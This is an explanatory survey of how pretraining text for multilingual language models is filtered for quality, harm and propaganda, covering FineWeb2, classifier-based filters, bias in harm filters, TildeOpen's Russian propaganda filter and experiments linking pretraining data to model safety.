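The older kind of filter applies rules to a page's form, such as how long its words are or how often its text repeats. Limits chosen for English work poorly in other languages, since Chinese words are shorter than English ones and German words are longer. Penedo and colleagues therefore calculated FineWeb2's limits from statistics for each language. They compared several ways of doing this by training 207 small models in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish.

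The best method for setting the limits differed between groups of rules. For one group, it was to choose the limit that would discard 10 percent of the language's Wikipedia, and for another, the limit that would discard the same share of text as the English limit discards in English. The developers used similar experiments to set the confidence thresholds for language labels. Arabic and Russian models did best when trained only on pages with a confidence above 0.8, while the Swahili model did best with a threshold of about 0.3, which still removed almost 65 percent of the pages.

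Many of the limits depend on what encyclopedia text looks like. For languages without a Wikipedia, the developers took the statistics from the text used to train their labelling tool, which in many small languages is mainly scripture. A filter with limits fitted to scripture might discard a page of forum chat because its punctuation is unusual. Penedo and colleagues could not test this, because these languages have too little text to train a model on.

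Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, models trained on a dataset that specialists had designed for that language alone beat the FineWeb2 models.

### Classifiers that score documents

Rules about form cannot distinguish a chemistry lesson from a well-punctuated advertisement, so newer filters add a classifier that scores each page's content. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each language. They used mostly exam questions and instructions with replies as examples of good text, and random pages from FineWeb2 as examples of poor text. An existing multilingual model converts the start of each page into 768 numbers, which the classifier uses to estimate how closely the page resembles the good examples.

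The team kept the top 10 percent of pages in Chinese, German and French, but 56 percent in Arabic and 65 percent in Danish, which have less text. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, a model trained on the selected pages matched one trained on ordinary FineWeb2 while using as little as 15 percent of the training tokens. Using a single collection of regional exam questions as the only good examples gave worse results than using no classifier, perhaps because the collection is small and its German part consists mostly of driving-licence questions.

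Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, defined quality as educational value. Fifteen people rated 511 English documents on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team used software to translate the documents into 35 European languages. They used the ratings to choose three language models, had each model rate up to 500,000 web pages per language, and trained small classifiers to reproduce the models' ratings. Their filter keeps a page only if all three classifiers rank it above a chosen percentile.

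In two newer papers, researchers tested whether filtering text in a language requires a classifier trained on examples in that language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text and used it to filter French. The French model trained on the filtered text averaged 41.5 percent on eight tests, compared with 40.9 percent using a classifier trained on French and 39.5 percent using no classifier. The first two are effectively tied, because a different random sample of training examples could shift the French average by 0.8 points. The researchers cannot tell whether their classifiers recognise good writing or only formatting, such as Wikipedia's, that looks the same in every language.

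In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended English filters to more than 100 languages. They had a language model translate about five million pages into English and scored the translations with two existing English classifiers. They then trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. The table compares the results of all five projects.

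| Filter | Share of pages or text kept | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to each language (Penedo and colleagues) | varies by language | better than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages |
| One classifier per language (Messmer and colleagues) | 10% to 65% of pages | same MMLU score with as little as 15% of the tokens |
| Educational value, looser cutoff (Ali and colleagues) | 4.8% more text than FineWeb2 | scores 4.3% higher than with FineWeb2 |
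| Educational value, stricter cutoff (Ali and colleagues) | 15.8% less text than FineWeb2 | scores 6.7% higher than with FineWeb2 |
| One classifier for many languages (Turki and colleagues) | 10% or 15% of French pages | French average up from 39.5% to 40.6% or 42.1% |
| English classifiers extended by translation (Sabolčec and colleagues) | 10% of pages | average up from 38.5% to 41.4% in a small model |

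In an 8-billion-parameter model, the last method raised the average only from 52.9 to 53.4 percent. But that model had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the team switched to filtered text for the final 63 billion.

### What these tests measure

All five projects judged their filters by how well the resulting models did on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and similar skills. None measured refusal, political framing or expressed values, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover bias or diversity.

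The closest exception is a pair of tests of regional and cultural knowledge that Sabolčec and colleagues used to check whether English classifiers favour English-speaking culture. On the cultural test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6 percent after filtering with their method, 61.4 percent with the best existing multilingual filter, and 59.3 percent with a version of their classifier trained only on English text. Relying on English alone may therefore reduce a model's cultural knowledge somewhat. Results for single countries are too noisy to interpret. On questions about France, for example, the model scored 57 percent with their method and 64 percent with the existing filter, a difference that could be one question out of 14. The tests also don't show whether filtering changes a model's values, because a model can know a country's customs without expressing the values of its people.

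Messmer and colleagues used MMLU questions both as examples of good text for their filter and as a test of the resulting models. To check for leaked answers, they removed documents that overlapped with the tests, and the French results barely changed. The gains are therefore real, but because the researchers selected text that resembles exams and then tested the models on an exam, the gains are weak evidence about how a model would answer someone who asks whether to leave a marriage.

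### English and French text of equal quality

Quality filters also change the amount of text, so it can be hard to tell whether an effect comes from quality or quantity. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training fixed and varied quality and language separately.

A model trained half on English and half on French web text scored 53.5 percent on English common-sense tests, compared with 56.3 percent for a model trained only on English. The French text might have interfered with the English, or it might have been of lower quality. To find out which, the researchers used two English collections, ordinary web text from mC4 and a collection filtered for educational value, along with French translations of both. With the same content in both languages, they could vary the quality of the text in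 each language separately.

With educational text in both languages, the bilingual model came within 1 point of the English-only model. When the text in one language was better than in the other, English scores fell by about 2 points on average, and they fell further with ordinary web text in both languages. Unequal quality therefore explains much of the original gap. This result depends on long training. After 30,000 steps instead of 200,000, even the bilingual model trained on educational text in both languages was 2 to 2.5 points behind.

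The poorer text in this experiment was ordinary English web text, not the mislabelled or garbled pages common in small languages, so the experiment varied how informative the text was more than how noisy it was. A Chinese version compared educational text from the Chinese web with similarly selected educational text translated from English. The model trained on the translated text did worse on an exam written in Chinese. Seto and colleagues suggest that the English text covers fewer of the exam's topics. Good text translated from one language may therefore be no substitute for text written in another, but the study tested knowledge and common sense, not values.

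### How a quality filter could raise the share of state media

A filter that improves exam scores could also change who controls the remaining text. In Waight's study, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. Suppose, with invented retention rates, that a filter keeps 10 percent of all documents but 30 percent of these, because they are grammatical and well edited. Of a million documents, 16,400 match state media before filtering. Afterwards 4,920 of them remain in a corpus of 100,000, so their share is now 4.9 percent. In general,

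new share = old share × (share of state-media documents kept / share of all documents kept)

The filter has removed 70 percent of the state-media documents but tripled their share of the remaining text. If the developer trains for a fixed number of tokens, the share matters more than the count, because the model sees each remaining document more often. If the filter instead kept only 3 percent of the state-media documents, their share would fall to 0.5 percent.

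The formula also implies that a filter that keeps 10 percent of all documents can raise the share of one kind of text by a factor of at most 10. One that keeps 56 percent, the rate Messmer and colleagues used for Arabic, can raise it by a factor of at most 1.8. Developers filter most strictly in languages with the most text, so filters can change the mix of sources most in languages such as Chinese. In languages with little text, the corpus stays closer to the mix found on the web.

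None of the five projects reports how much state media passes its filter. Turki and colleagues expect good text to have formal grammar, specialised vocabulary and dense information, and an official report on grain production has all three. A classifier for educational value might instead filter out state media, since political slogans have little educational value. Researchers could measure the effect of Messmer's filter without training a model, because the Chinese text is public both before and after filtering. They would only need to match both versions against the same collections of scripted news.

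### What harm-reduction filters remove

Some developers also filter text to remove abuse and pornography. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested seven filters on pages from Common Crawl. They identified the people named on each page and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

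| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
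| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers usually removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, though most removal rates were below 1 percent. Pornography is part of the reason, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. Some removals were mistakes. For example, "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list, so that filter would discard a sentence that only said who someone was married to.

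The filters also disagree about what counts as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

The last two filters in the table screen for quality, not harm, and they removed more mentions of men. They are poor at removing harmful text. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69.3 percent of those the other filters had flagged, so by the formula above, the flagged share of the text rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of the flagged ones, so the flagged share rose slightly. Developers who rely on a quality filter to make text safer could end up with more harmful training text.

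Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. They also studied only English, where word lists and classifiers work best. WildGuard barely works in Tamil, and a harm classifier that weak would leave most of the abuse in a Tamil corpus or remove harmless pages at random. Sabolčec and colleagues suggest using the same translation method to extend English toxicity filters to other languages, but leave this to future work.

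### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how the Latvian company Tilde filtered pretraining text on political grounds for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. One of the filter's two stages, applied to every language, removed websites on public and custom blacklists of disinformation sources, including outlets under European Union sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator.

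They still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. To remove it, they sorted the text into 200 topics using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. They then deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues defend the filter by pointing to deliberate attempts to influence language models. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. The team cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their replies. The team also says that removing sanctioned outlets is a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

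That last argument applies to the blacklist of sanctioned sites but not to the choice of topics, which the developers made themselves. Filtering by topic also can't distinguish which side a document takes. Reports on the invasion by independent Russian journalists and accounts by Russian-speaking Ukrainians contain many of the same words as a state broadcaster's report. An advice page for gay teenagers could be grouped with an attack on them. The filter would delete all of these and leave the model with little Russian text on either side.

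Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and another government could use the same method to remove reports it dislikes. But leaving the text unfiltered is also a choice, because the model then trains on whatever mixture a state or its propagandists have put online. Tilde published its criteria, which at least lets outsiders dispute them.

It is unknown whether the filter changed the model's politics. The team tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge, memorisation and translation, and had professional editors count its language errors in Latvian and Estonian. They did not compare it with a copy trained with the deleted 5 percent of text included. That comparison would involve asking both models the same questions about Ukraine in Russian and in Latvian. The filtered model still learned about the war from its other languages, so its Russian answers might come to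 resemble its Ukrainian or English ones, depending on how well political opinions transfer between languages.

### Experiments that measure safety

A few experiments, all mainly in English, have changed the pretraining text and then measured safety. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered text but did about as well on other tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so the filter removed knowledge without teaching the models to refuse.

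Maini and colleagues went beyond filtering in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They rewrote harmful web pages in a safer context, added examples of refusals and moral explanations, and marked harmful passages with a special label during pretraining. On standard safety tests, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. That drop reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't show that deleting text would be enough.

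Removing harmful text can even make a model's toxicity harder to suppress later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More abusive text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. The researchers could then suppress toxicity more effectively, with less damage to other abilities. Similarly, Stranisci and Hardmeier describe an earlier experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models worse at recognising it.

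These experiments show that pretraining text can affect safety, and that the effect of filtering it depends on the aim. Deleting text works best when the knowledge itself is dangerous, such as how to culture a pathogen. It may work badly when the model needs to recognise something to avoid it, as with insults or incitement.

### What might carry over to other languages

A filter meant to remove knowledge would have to work in every language in the corpus. If a developer deleted the English pages about a pathogen but kept equivalent pages in Russian or Chinese, the model could learn the facts from those pages and, through cross-lingual transfer, state them in English. Filtering would be weakest in the languages with the worst classifiers, although many of them have very little technical text to remove.

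The finding about toxic text suggests that a model whose only text in a language is scripture and Wikipedia may fail to recognise a threat that any speaker would understand, because it has seen few modern insults in that language. The corpus would look exceptionally clean, but post-training in that language might have little to build on. The model could still learn the general idea of abuse from English, as Llama 3.1 seems to have done with harmful requests in Swahili. No experiment has varied the amount of abusive text in a small language and then tested refusal, so this is a conjecture.

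The best evidence on political framing still comes from adding text, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news. Removing such news from a large corpus might not have an equal and opposite effect, because the model could learn the same claims from text in another language.

Researchers could begin with the 8-billion-parameter models that Sabolčec and colleagues have already trained, which differ only in the filter applied to the final 63 billion tokens. They could give each model the same post-training, then compare the models' refusals, accounts of disputed events and answers to moral dilemmas in several languages. A null result would be only weak evidence that filtering has no effect, because the filtered text is less than 1 percent of what these models were trained on. But Waight's experiment changed political answers with far less text at the end of training, so a difference might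 well appear.
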